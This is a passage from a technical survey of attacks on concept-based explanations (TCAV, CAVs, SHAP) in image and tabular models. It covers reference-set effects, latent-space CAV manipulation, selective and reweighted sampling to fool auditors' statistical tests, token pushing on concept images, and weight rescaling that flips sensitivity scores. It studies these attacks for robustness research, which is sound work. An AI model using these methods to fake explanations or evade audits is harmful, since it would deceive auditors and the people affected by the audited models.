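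Other prompt comparisons change both the positive and the negative examples. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) compares probes for harmful requests on an easy and a hard dataset. In the hard dataset, the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, and prompt length alone separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.69 in the easy dataset. The two datasets also take their harmful requests from different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that different types of prompt produce steering vectors that point in different directions. The types differ in the instructions and worked examples placed before a question, and these appear in both the positive and the negative prompts.

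Whether the reference is zero or an average also affects the similarities between concepts in language models. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) computes directions for single words by subtracting the mean activation of 100 baseline words. Without this subtraction, a component common to all words dominates the cosine similarities between concepts.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) build the dependence on the reference into their definition of a concept vector. They had language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 concepts and their opposites, such as honesty and deception, with the two stories in each pair sharing a setting and characters. The vector is the mean activation on the concept stories minus the mean on the opposite stories, so the opposite stories are the reference set. They argue that the concept and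 its opposite together define the direction. For example, a vector for "calm" computed against the average of many other emotions would mostly measure pleasant against unpleasant, because most of those emotions are negative. Using "anxious" as the reference instead would capture a more specific contrast.

### Redraws compared with changes of source

Changing the source of the stories altered the vectors more than sampling noise did. Scherbakov and colleagues computed two vectors for each concept from separate halves of the stories, with 500 concept stories and 500 opposite stories in each half. The median cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.994 to 0.995 across three language models, an angle of about 6 degrees. Two models had written the stories, each contributing 500 concept stories and 500 opposite stories. When the two vectors came from stories written by different models,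 the similarity fell to between 0.865 and 0.873, or about 30 degrees.

The numbers of stories were equal, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. The vectors still classified the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUC of at least 0.993, so classification accuracy again did not reveal the change in direction.

Changing the language or the genre had smaller effects. The table sets these results beside those from images.

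| Experiment | What changed | Estimator | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherbakov and colleagues | New draw of both sets | Difference of means | 0.994–0.995 |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Language of both sets | Difference of means | 0.947–0.959 |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Genre of both sets | Difference of means | 0.914–0.920 |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Writer of both sets | Difference of means | 0.865–0.873 |
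| Schmalwasser and colleagues | New draw of the reference set | FastCAV | 0.60–0.83 |
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | New draw of the reference set | SVM | 0.22–0.45 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Photo collection for both sets | Logistic regression | 0.087 |

The rows are comparable only within one experiment, because the sample sizes, networks and estimators differ between experiments. An SVM vector trained with 60 random reference images can change more when those images are redrawn than a difference-of-means vector with 500 stories on each side changes when a different writer supplies the stories. A low similarity alone therefore does not show that the source changed. With only 8 stories on each side, story vectors from different draws had a similarity of at most 0.39 to 0.47, even though they classified new stories with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.93.

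Averaging CAVs over many reference sets makes it easier to tell random noise from the effect of changing the source. When Nicolson and colleagues redrew the random reference set for "striped" in an ImageNet network, each new CAV emphasized different parts of the picture. Averaged over many redraws, the weights were spread evenly. Averaging would not remove the difference between two writers or two photo collections.

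No published experiment appears to report the similarity between two CAVs computed from the same concept images, one with ImageNet photographs as the reference set and the other with Gaussian noise or matched counterexamples. This comparison would completely isolate the effect of the reference set. There also appears to be no published measurement of how often such a swap moves a TCAV score across 0.5, compared with drawing a new reference set from the same source. Nicolson and colleagues had the necessary vectors for the lesion concepts, but they compared different concepts within each reference set, not the same concept across the two sets.

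Researchers still choose different kinds of reference sets. *ConEx* (2026), a method for marking the parts of an image that matter to a concept, computes difference-of-means CAVs. Its reference set for each concept consists of image regions that show other concepts. The method discovers its concepts automatically, so each concept's vector depends on which others it finds.

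## Reversing test scores by manipulating the vector in latent space

Nobody in the experiments described so far was trying to produce a particular score. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who wants specific TCAV scores, starting with the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the CAV itself.

### The attack step by step

For each class k, the attacker first picks a sign s_k, either +1 or −1, that the class's sensitivity scores should not have. This can be the sign an unmanipulated CAV would give or the opposite one. For zebras, choosing +1 means aiming for negative scores and a TCAV score near 0, and choosing −1 means aiming for positive scores and a TCAV score near 1.

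The attacker then counts the scores that still have the unwanted sign. With z_i for the class gradient of input i, the count is

L(w) = Σ_k Σ_(i in class k) 1[s_k (z_i · w) > 0]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a class with s_k = +1, its part of the count divided by its number of inputs is simply the TCAV score. For a class with s_k = −1, it is one minus the TCAV score, as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero.

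An optimiser cannot minimise this count by following its slope. A tiny change in w usually changes no sign at all, so the count stays flat and then jumps. Schnoor and colleagues therefore replace each jump with the sigmoid σ, the function used in logistic regression, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

L_smooth(w) = Σ_k Σ_(i in class k) σ(s_k (z_i · w))

A score far on the unwanted side adds almost 1 to this sum, a score far on the wanted side adds almost 0, and a score of zero adds one half. Small changes in w now change the sum, so an optimiser can lower it gradually. The optimiser's final vector is the manipulated CAV.

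In the toy example with five zebra images, the original CAV of (0.8, 0.6) gave four positive sensitivities. Suppose the attacker wants to avoid positive sensitivities and starts from the zero vector. The sigmoid has the same slope for every image there, so the first step goes in the opposite direction to the sum of the five gradients. That sum is (4, 0.5), so the step goes in the direction (−4, −0.5). Only image C then has a positive sensitivity, and the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Further optimisation gains almost nothing, because images C and E have exactly opposite gradients. One of them will have a positive sensitivity unless the vector is exactly perpendicular to both gradients.

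### The demonstration on CIFAR-10

Schnoor and colleagues tried the attack on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, at the convolutional layer layer3.0.conv2, in the third of the network's four stages. They used three classes and two sign patterns (s_1, s_2, s_3), and their histograms show the sensitivity scores of each class under each pattern. Changing the pattern changes the CAV, which changes the scores of the three classes. An attacker can thus use a single vector to manipulate the scores of several classes at once. The paper gives no success rate, such as the share of inputs in each class that ended up with the wanted sign, so the histograms illustrate the attack but don't measure how well it works.

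The printed objective also differs from the one above because it multiplies w by the activations of each class's inputs, whereas the sensitivity score multiplies w by their class gradients. The two products can have different signs. If the zebra images all had activations near (6, 5), the vector (1, −1.5) would give a negative product with each activation, but the sensitivities of images A, B, D and E would still be positive and the TCAV score would be 0.8. Minimising the formula as printed could therefore leave the TCAV score unchanged. The formula is probably loose notation, since the plotted values are sensitivity scores, which the paper defines through gradients.

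A bigger gap is that neither version of the objective contains concept or reference examples. The optimised vector does not have to separate striped pictures from any others, and the paper does not describe reference inputs from which a user would compute it. Schnoor and colleagues call this an attack "at the latent space". The attack shows how a freely chosen vector can change the scores, but not that someone could obtain that vector by choosing the non-concept examples.

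A dishonest company that publishes only scores can invent them without using any algorithm. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) makes this point about fairness audits and concludes that a company must also publish some data to be trusted. For CAVs, that would mean publishing the probe dataset so that others can recompute the vector. An attacker would then need a reference set that produces the manipulated CAV.

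### Which sign patterns a vector can produce

The success of the optimisation is not surprising, because a layer with many units leaves the attacker a great deal of freedom. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the class gradients of m inputs. If these gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then for any list b of m desired scores the vector

w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ b

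satisfies Zw = b. The attacker can choose the sign for each image separately, and even the size of each score.

The gradients can be linearly independent only if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. In a common adaptation of ResNet-18 to CIFAR-10 images, layer3.0.conv2 outputs 256 channels of 8 × 8 numbers, or 16,384 in all. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and the 3,000 gradients of three classes can easily be independent in that many dimensions. Independence is even easier to achieve in a TCAV test with 50 zebra images, which has only 50 gradients.

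With more inputs than units, some patterns become impossible. For m gradients in general position in d dimensions, the number of attainable sign patterns is

2 × Σ_(j=0)^(d−1) (m−1 choose j)

This count equals 2^m, the number of all patterns, when m is at most d, and half of that when m = 2d. The toy example has only two dimensions, images A and D have parallel gradients, and C and E have opposite ones, so there are three distinct lines and 6 of the 32 patterns are attainable.

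The attacker needs only the pattern in which every score has the wanted sign. A vector that produces this pattern exists unless some weighted average of the signed gradients s_k z_i, with no negative weights, equals zero. If the gradients of a class point in largely the same direction, such a vector can exist for far more inputs than the layer has units.

At the last hidden layer before a linear output, all inputs of a class share one gradient, so every TCAV score is 0 or 1. If three classes have independent gradients, an attacker can choose a CAV that produces any of the eight combinations of scores. The attacker may be more restricted when manipulating every class at once, because training with the usual loss and a penalty on large weights pushes the sum of all the class gradients at this layer towards zero. If the sum is exactly zero, the sensitivities of all the classes also add up to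 zero, so no CAV can raise every output.

If a vector in 16,384 dimensions can be chosen so that its dot products with 50 gradients have any desired signs, it may fit peculiarities of those 50 images and have little effect on new zebra photographs. A vector based on what the gradients have in common, such as the one pointing away from their sum, should generalise better.

### The reference mean behind a chosen vector

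For the difference of means, it is easy to work out which reference set would produce a chosen vector. The concept examples stay fixed here, whereas Brown (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, perturbs the concept images. Let t be the direction the attacker wants. Only the direction affects the signs, so the CAV may be any positive multiple c of t:

μ_C − μ_R = c·t, and therefore μ_R = μ_C − c·t with c > 0

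The suitable reference means lie on a ray that starts at the concept mean and points opposite to t. In the toy example, μ_C = (5, 4) and t = (−0.6, 0.8), so the reference mean must be (5 + 0.6c, 4 − 0.8c) for some c > 0. At c = 5 this is (8, 0), the second source of reference images from the earlier sections.

The attacker would prefer a small c if the original reference mean lies far from the outer part of the ray, but a small c puts the reference images close to the concept images, which makes the two sets hard for a classifier to separate. The table lists some reference means for the toy example, again assuming a variance of 4 per unit. The last column gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

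| Reference mean | Distance from the original mean | CAV | TCAV score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), original | 0 | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 89% |
| (5.5, 3.2) | 5.0 | (−0.5, 0.8) | 0.2 | 59% |
| (8, 0) | 7.1 | (−3, 4) | 0.2 | 89% |
| (9, 4.5) | 8.7 | (−4, −0.5) | 0.2 | 84% |

Moving the reference set's mean to (5.5, 3.2) is nearly the smallest change that lowers the score to 0.2, but a careful user would reject the resulting vector because its accuracy is 59 per cent. With a mean of (8, 0), the accuracy is the same as for the original reference set.

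In a real layer, a CAV and a class gradient may be nearly perpendicular, so a much smaller change can reverse the sensitivity. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, turning the CAV by 6 degrees is enough. For a difference-of-means CAV, that means moving the reference mean by slightly more than a tenth of its distance from the concept mean. Walker found that a trained vector can rotate considerably with little loss, which suggests that such a change would barely affect accuracy.

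In a layer whose activations are never negative, points on the ray are possible mean activations only until a coordinate would become negative. If a unit in such a layer outputs zero for every concept example, no reference set can give the CAV a positive value for that unit. The layer in the CIFAR-10 demonstration does not have this restriction, because a convolution can output negative numbers.

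### Synthetic reference inputs

Schnoor and colleagues allow noise as non-concept examples, so these examples don't have to be photographs. An attacker who can submit synthetic inputs can adjust the pixels until the activations have roughly the desired mean.

Earlier work on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to mislead a network, shows that this kind of steering is possible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that changes a source image, within a small limit per pixel, until its activations in a chosen hidden layer resemble those of a target image from another class. Applied to a reference set, the method could give pictures of landscapes activations like those of zebra photographs, while anyone looking through the set would still see only landscapes.

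That method targets the activations of other images, so it does not show that an attacker can reach any point in latent space. It would also be hard to move the mean of a reference set far by altering only a few images. To move the mean activation of 50 reference images from (1, 1) to (9, 4.5) by replacing ten of them, an attacker would need replacements whose activations average (41, 18.5). Replacing a single image would require an activation of (401, 176). Such outliers would be obvious in a plot of the activations, but might not be in a plot of the pixels.

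### Selective choice among genuine images

An attacker limited to unaltered photographs can still choose which ones to include, but each possible reference mean is then an average of activations from the available photographs. If the pool contains fewer images than the layer has units, these averages all lie in a lower-dimensional slice of latent space, and the ray for an exact direction t will usually miss it. A vector optimised freely in 16,384 dimensions is therefore unlikely to be the CAV of any selection from 10,000 photographs.

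The attacker does not need an exact direction, however, only the right signs. Let ω_j be the weight of photograph j in the reference set, with activation a_j. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The sensitivity for input i is

z_i · μ_C − Σ_j ω_j (z_i · a_j)

For each input whose score should be negative, the attacker needs the sum to exceed z_i · μ_C. These conditions are linear inequalities in the weights, which standard software can solve. One set of weights can satisfy them all unless there is some weighted average of the gradients along which no photograph in the pool lies further than the concept mean. When the concept is striped fabric and the class is zebra, zebra photographs probably lie further along most of the gradients, so including them in the pool makes the inequalities much easier to satisfy.

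How selective the attacker must be depends on the gap between the concept mean and the pool mean along the gradient. The simplest attack keeps only the photographs that lie furthest along the gradient. Assuming that the pool's positions along the gradient are normally distributed, the table gives the largest share of the pool that the attacker can keep and still bring the sensitivity to zero. The last two columns give the resulting shift of the reference mean in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical error of a random sample's mean.

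| Gap in standard deviations | Share of the pool kept | Shift with 50 images | Shift with 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 38% | 7.1 | 22 |
| 2 | 5.8% | 14 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.35% | 21 | 67 |

An attacker could find enough suitable images. Even for a gap of three standard deviations, a pool of about 14,000 photographs contains 50 of them, and ImageNet has over a million photographs. Hiding the attack would be harder, because a test of the mean along this gradient would detect any shift above about two standard errors. With 50 images, an attacker could hide only the reversal of a weak sensitivity, which would be reversed in about one in 13 random draws anyway. With 500 images, the test would detect even that reversal.

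This assumes that the checker tests the right direction. A checker who compares only brightness, subject matter or the network's final outputs could miss a large shift along the gradients of an earlier layer.

### Biased background samples for Shapley values

No one appears to have published an experiment with selective sampling on CAVs, but researchers have tried it on SHAP, a related and widely used explanation method based on Shapley values from game theory. SHAP explains a prediction by comparing it with the model's outputs on background examples and dividing the difference among the input's features. The background examples correspond to the reference set, and parts of the SHAP software draw 100 of them at random if the user supplies more.

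Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, imagine a company whose model favours one group, such as men. The company says that the model does not use gender directly and that the disparity comes from acceptable features. To check this, an auditor asks for a sample of the data from each group and runs SHAP on the samples. The company cherry-picks one of the two samples without changing the model.

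Drawing honest samples repeatedly and keeping the best one works badly, because the results cluster around the true value. Laberge and colleagues instead give each genuine background example a weight and sample according to the weights. If φ_j is the sensitive feature's attribution (its share of the difference) when example j alone is the background, then a large sample gives approximately

attribution = Σ_j ω_j φ_j

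The weights minimise the size of this sum plus a penalty, λ times the Wasserstein distance between the model's outputs on the biased and the honest background. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Raising λ makes the manipulation harder to notice but limits its extent. The method extends an idea that Fukuchi and colleagues used to select a fair-looking subset of a company's decisions. They proved that a small Wasserstein distance limits how well one common statistical test can detect the bias.

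Difference-of-means sensitivity is also linear in the weights ω_j, so the same algorithm, almost unchanged, could lower a class's average sensitivity. A TCAV score is not linear in the weights because it depends on the signs of the sensitivities, but an attacker could add the inequalities above as constraints.

Laberge and colleagues gave the auditor the model's outputs on the whole dataset. The auditor used two tests, one on the mean of the outputs and one on their whole distribution, with a combined false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. The company knew the tests and accepted only weights that the tests flagged in fewer than 10 per cent of simulated samples. In 46 attacks with samples of 200, the median reduction in the sensitive feature's attribution was about 90 per cent on the reoffending and bank marketing datasets and about 50 per cent on the income and crime datasets. The auditor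 consistently failed to detect the fraud.

An earlier attack, which altered the background examples with a genetic algorithm, did much worse. It ignored correlations between features and produced unrealistic records, and the tests soon detected it on two of the datasets. The tests detected it less often on the income data, but the largest reductions there were only about 15 per cent after two and a half hours of computing.

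Two differences make it hard to transfer the success rates to CAVs. First, Laberge and colleagues shrank an attribution towards zero, and even a 90 per cent reduction leaves its sign unchanged. A TCAV score changes only when sensitivities cross zero, by however small a margin. Second, the auditor tested only outputs. SHAP attributions add up to the difference between the average outputs on the two samples, so an attacker who keeps the outputs looking normal can still shift attribution from gender to other features. For a difference-of-means CAV at the last hidden layer, the sensitivity is a difference between average class outputs, so testing those outputs would detect the manipulation directly. In earlier layers, outputs and sensitivities are less closely linked, which gives the attacker more room to avoid detection.

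### Better tests and larger samples

The auditor in that study had limited information, but Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, gave a supervisory authority the full dataset and seven statistical tests, some of which also compared the input features. The company aimed to raise the disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable decisions in the less favoured group divided by the rate in the other group. A common legal threshold is 0.8. For five of the seven datasets, the table gives the highest ratio that any attack reached in a sample that passed all the tests.

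| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| US census, travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| US census, public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no gain |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests prevented the company from passing on two of these datasets, but on the other three it could reach the threshold even with the larger sample. The bank fraud dataset was the most vulnerable because only about 1 per cent of its outcomes were positive, so changing a few records was enough. Larger samples reduced the scope for manipulation throughout, as expected from the standard errors in the CAV calculation.

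Attacks that changed the records' features were easy to detect, but reweighting genuine records or replacing some with others from the same dataset often went unnoticed. The reweighting relies on a theorem that applies to any average. If the target is a weighted average of the genuine values with all weights positive, and the values' covariance matrix is invertible, a unique set of weights reaches the target with the least change to the distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. These weights are exponential, like those in Owen's equation for logistic regression. Applied to activations instead of records, the theorem gives the least conspicuous way to move a reference mean to a chosen point. The covariance condition fails if the layer has more units than the pool has images, but the attacker can then apply the theorem to positions along a few class gradients.

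Lafargue and colleagues note that pixel distances measure similarity between images poorly, and suggest comparing images in a latent space. For CAVs, the natural choice is the activation space of the layer under test, because the vector is computed from that layer's activations.

*RelShap* (2026) is more reassuring about honest use. It argues that the choice of reference data for Shapley explanations has a negligible effect as long as the data follow the model's training distribution, and that problems come from substantial shifts away from it. The difference-of-means formula is partly consistent with this, since two sources with the same mean activation give the same expected CAV. But CAV users have not agreed on a distribution that the reference set should follow. Someone who wants a different score can openly declare a different source, such as outdoor photographs or Gaussian noise, and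 sample from it honestly. The sample would then pass every test that compares it with its declared source.

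## Attacks through the concept examples and the other inputs

The non-concept examples are one of four things an attacker could tamper with. Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge, whose attack on TCAV first appeared as a preprint in 2021, describe a concept-based explanation as a function of the model, the concept examples, the non-concept examples and the inputs to be explained. For TCAV, those inputs are the pictures of one class, such as zebras. In the latent-space attack of Schnoor and colleagues, the attacker bypasses all four and chooses the vector directly.

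In an audit, different people may control these inputs. The company under audit trains the model and can change it until the auditor receives a copy. Concept examples often come from a public collection, such as the Describable Textures Dataset, so anyone who maintains or redistributes the collection could alter them. An auditor can draw reference images from ImageNet without the company's help. But for a medical or financial model, the company may own the only suitable data, and would then supply both the reference set and the inputs to be explained.

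Brown and Kvinge focus on the concept examples and call them a single point of failure, because many people reuse the same few images. They assume the attacker can read and change these images and has a copy of the model or a similar one. In their example, the attacker wants to discredit a stop-sign classifier by making "red" seem unimportant to it, or "blue sky" seem important. A company under audit would more likely want to hide that its model relies on something it shouldn't.

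### Token pushing

Brown and Kvinge call the concept examples tokens and their attack token pushing. It changes the pixels of each concept image slightly so that the image's activation moves towards a chosen point. In the untargeted version, that point is μ_U, the mean activation of images unrelated to the concept. For a concept image x_i, the attacker looks for the change

δ_i = argmin ‖f(x_i + δ) − μ_U‖, with no entry of δ larger than 8/255 in size

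Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the limit is about 3 per cent of the full range. The attacker takes 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that reduces the distance, then trims any change that exceeds the limit back to it. The targeted version replaces μ_U with μ_T, the mean activation of images of another concept.

The attack never computes a CAV, a class gradient or a TCAV score, so the attacker doesn't need to know which explanation method the user will apply, as long as the method trains a linear classifier on the activations.

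For the difference of means, the effect on the vector is easy to work out. Suppose that the targeted attack moves the concept mean a share s of the way to μ_T in a straight line. The CAV becomes

w = (1 − s)(μ_C − μ_R) + s(μ_T − μ_R)

The resulting CAV is a mixture of the CAVs for the two concepts, and if it isn't rescaled, its sensitivity score is the same mixture of their scores. If a honeycomb image has a sensitivity of −1 to "corgi" and +3 to "honeycombed", moving the corgi pictures a little over a quarter of the way towards honeycombed textures makes the image's "corgi" score positive.

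The same formula makes the untargeted attack look surprisingly weak. Brown and Kvinge computed μ_U from 1,000 random ImageNet images and also drew the reference sets at random from ImageNet, so μ_U and μ_R are nearly equal. The CAV is then approximately

w = (1 − s)(μ_C − μ_R)

The vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction. In the toy example, moving the concept mean from (5, 4) halfway to (1, 1) changes the CAV from (4, 3) to (2, 1.5), and the TCAV score stays at 0.8.

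Small pixel changes shift some units more easily than others, so real activations don't move in a straight line. If the attacker could change only the first unit, the concept mean would move to (1, 4), the CAV would become (0, 3) and the score would fall to 0.6. Sampling noise also changes the direction of a short vector more easily than that of a long one.

### Results for stripes and zebras

For the main test, Brown and Kvinge used GoogLeNet, 40 striped images and 70 non-overlapping reference sets of 50 ImageNet images each. They trained one CAV per reference set, first with the clean striped images and then with the attacked ones. They targeted several layers, one at a time, and measured the attack's effect in both the targeted layer and the others.

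The reported scores, given in the table for four layers, are magnitude scores rather than the usual TCAV fractions. A magnitude score is the average sensitivity of the class's images, so 0.69 does not mean that 69 per cent of the zebra images had a positive sensitivity to stripes.

| Striped images | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
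| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attack aimed at the same layer | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Most effective attack aimed at another layer | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

An attack aimed at the layer under test lowered the score by 38 to 58 per cent. Gaussian noise had little effect in three of the layers, but in mixed3b it accounted for more than half of the drop. For each of the four layers, at least one attack aimed at a different layer lowered the score more than the attack aimed at that layer. This can happen because the attacker minimises a distance between activations, and the shortest distance does not always give the lowest score.

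Every average in the table is still positive. The drop from 0.69 to 0.29 means that the zebra output responds less to the vector, but each image's sensitivity may have kept its sign. The paper's definition of the magnitude score also doesn't specify the length of the CAV, so a change in length could account for part of the drop.

The effect varied by class and layer. For the concept "scaly" and several snake classes, the attack generally lowered the scores considerably, but it made little difference for green snakes in layer mixed3b.

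To see whether a user could spot the tampering, Brown and Kvinge also generated some pictures that align strongly with the clean vectors and others that align strongly with the attacked ones. Apart from their unnatural colours, the pictures for the attacked vectors still resembled stripes, honeycombs and scales. This suggests the attacked vectors had weakened or tilted but still encoded much of the original concept.

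### What the 70 reference sets control for

Brown and Kvinge used 70 reference sets to check that the result did not depend on which negative examples they chose. The error margins in their results for stripes are at most 0.11, so chance variation between the sets cannot explain the larger drops. But all 70 sets came from ImageNet, so the check covers only different samples from one distribution and cannot show how the attack would work with another.

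The untargeted attack shortens the difference-of-means vector without turning it only if μ_U equals μ_R. In the toy example, the other source of reference images has mean (8, 0), which gives a clean CAV of (−3, 4). Pushing the striped images halfway to (1, 1) changes the CAV to (−5, 2.5), which is slightly longer and turned by 27 degrees. The same altered images can therefore have quite different effects on two users with different reference sets.

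One experiment in the paper computes relative CAVs, so it uses another kind of reference set. Before the attack, stripes mattered more for zebras than dots or zigzags did. After an untargeted attack on the striped images, dots mattered far more than stripes in all three layers examined, and zigzags mattered at least slightly more than stripes.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the other concepts' images as each concept's reference set. If the experiment did this, the altered striped images also served as non-concept examples for "dotted" and "zigzagged". The experiment would then have accidentally tested a tampered reference set, although it cannot separate that effect from the change in the "striped" vector. Brown and Kvinge's questions for later work include deliberate attacks on the non-concept examples, the model and the inputs to be explained.

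### Making an irrelevant concept look important

In the targeted attack, Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures to move their activations towards the mean activation of honeycombed textures. This raised the magnitude scores of all three concepts for the class "honeycomb" in every layer shown. A user would conclude that the network uses the corgi concept to classify honeycombs.

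In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) later tested this with ordinary TCAV fractions. They pushed "dotted" images towards "striped" ones in mixed5a, a late layer of GoogLeNet. The TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96 in that layer, and its average across layers rose from 0.46 to 0.75, so an attack on one layer again affected others. This is much clearer evidence that token pushing can change a conclusion than the magnitude scores were, because a nearly neutral concept came to look decisive. However, it covers only one concept and one class.

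He et al. ran the attack to test their method, which fuses the CAVs from many layers into one vector and projects it back into each layer. With the fused vector, the score in mixed5a rose only from 0.38 to 0.49, but the average across layers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, crossing the neutral value. Part of the apparent robustness may come from the training, which penalises differences in score between layers. An attacker who knew about the fusion could also target several layers at once, which He et al. did not test.

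### Other networks and another explanation method

Token pushing does not require access to the model being explained. Brown and Kvinge computed altered striped images on GoogLeNet and used them to explain two other ImageNet networks, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. The magnitude scores for zebras fell significantly in all three MobileNetV2 layers tested and in four of the five transformer blocks. An attacker could therefore prepare the images on a publicly available model and put them in a shared collection for others to use.

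The altered images also affected faceted feature visualisation, a method that generates a picture to activate one unit strongly and uses a CAV to steer the picture towards a concept. Brown and Kvinge measured the perceptual distance between the generated pictures. Pictures from two runs with different sets of clean examples were 0.26 apart, while pictures made with the altered examples were 1.34 and 1.39 from those.

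Gaussian noise in the concept images had almost as large an effect, with distances of 1.14 and 1.21, so most of the change in these visualisations can occur without an attacker. Brown and Kvinge conclude that such methods are brittle even without an attack, and may also fail when concept images differ naturally from the training images.

### Altering the images to be explained

Tampering with the zebra pictures leaves the CAV unchanged and alters only the class gradients. Altering one of 50 pictures can change the TCAV score by at most 0.02, whereas the concept examples affect the sensitivity of every picture. But whoever supplies the pictures can also choose which ones to include. In the toy example, leaving out zebra image E raises the score from 0.8 to 1.

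Kim and colleagues reported a small test with adversarial images in the appendix of their original paper. They used a single step of the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the target class. This made a network classify both essentially random noise and ordinary pictures of other things, changed imperceptibly, as zebras. The TCAV score for stripes was high for real zebras, but the distribution of scores across concepts looked different for both kinds of fake zebra.

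Kim and colleagues suggested storing the usual scores for each class and raising an alert when the scores of a suspicious batch of images differ from them. They did not think the result was enough for a defence. Their attack targeted only the predicted class, so it does not show how well TCAV would withstand an attacker who also tried to reproduce a real zebra's scores.

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study of what such images do inside a network. They attacked pictures from eight ImageNet classes in five networks, which gave 42,000 altered images, and added 400 images with a visible adversarial patch. The activations of the attacked images moved further from those of the originals with each layer. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity between the two fell to nearly 0.2 for two of the attack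 methods.

Mikriukov and colleagues then split the drift into a few main directions. Moving an activation along one or two of these was enough to raise the output of the attacker's target class and lower that of the true class. The directions depended mostly on the target class, not on the original picture or the method of attack. This consistency gives some support to the idea of an alert, but they extracted their concepts automatically from the activations and did not compute TCAV scores.

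Other researchers have attacked the concepts themselves while keeping the predicted class. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, did this for concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then predict the class from that list. The attacker looks for a small change to the input that

maximises the change in the predicted concepts, while the predicted class stays the same.

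The attack can erase a concept, introduce one that is absent, or do both. In one knee X-ray, it produced a high value for bone spurs without changing the predicted severity of the disease. Sinha and colleagues warn that a doctor might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem that does not exist. Models that learned concepts and classes together were more vulnerable than models that learned the concepts first.

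*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) uses linear concept classifiers attached to a trained network, a setup much closer to CAVs. The attack searches for an image that violates a rule, such as "a sign that is not octagonal is not a stop sign". For this rule, it can produce an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although the concept classifier no longer detects an octagon. The paper uses these images mainly as extra training data. Retraining on them reduced a network's reliance on artificial coloured rectangles in traffic-sign pictures, in most cases slightly more than retraining on ordinary adversarial images did.

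These attacks change whether a classifier detects a concept in one image, while a TCAV score measures how a class output responds to the concept. For example, an attacker can stop the classifier from detecting an octagon without changing how strongly the stop-sign output responds to octagons.

### Altering the model

There appears to be no published attack that changes a network's weights to alter its TCAV scores. The closest work attacks other explanations of image classifiers. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) manipulated AlexNet and ResNet-50 so that two kinds of feature visualisation changed at once. Visual circuits, the small subnetworks identified as responsible for a behaviour, withstood this attack to some extent, but a modified version of the attack changed them too.

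For tabular data, the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes models that Slack and colleagues built to make SHAP and a similar method, LIME, produce misleading explanations. The models discriminated when predicting income and reoffending, but the explanations appeared fair, and accuracy barely fell.

A similar deception is conceivable for TCAV. A company could retrain its network so that close-ups of striped fabric produce different activations while predictions for ordinary photographs stay almost the same. This would have the same effect as token pushing, but the company would change the function f instead of the images. It would have to know roughly which concept images the auditor will use, which is easy if everyone uses the same public collection.

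For some estimators, an engineer can reverse a sensitivity score without changing any predictions. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. The engineer multiplies a unit's incoming weights and offset by a positive number k, then divides its outgoing weights by k. The two changes cancel, so the network gives the same output for every input.

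The unit's activations are now k times as large, and its entry in each class gradient is k times smaller. Its entry in a difference of means is k times as large, so its contribution to the sensitivity score stays the same. In Fisher's discriminant or unpenalised logistic regression, its entry is k times smaller, because a smaller weight on the larger activations gives the same output, and its contribution is divided by k².

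In the earlier example with unequal spreads, the logistic-regression limit was (0.75, 4) and the class gradient was (1, −1), so the sensitivity was 0.75 − 4 = −3.25. If the engineer multiplies the second unit by 3, its contribution shrinks from −4 to −0.44 and the sensitivity becomes +0.31. With the difference of means, the sensitivity is +2 both before and after the rescaling. A strong penalty also removes the effect, because it pulls the classifier's vector towards the difference of means.

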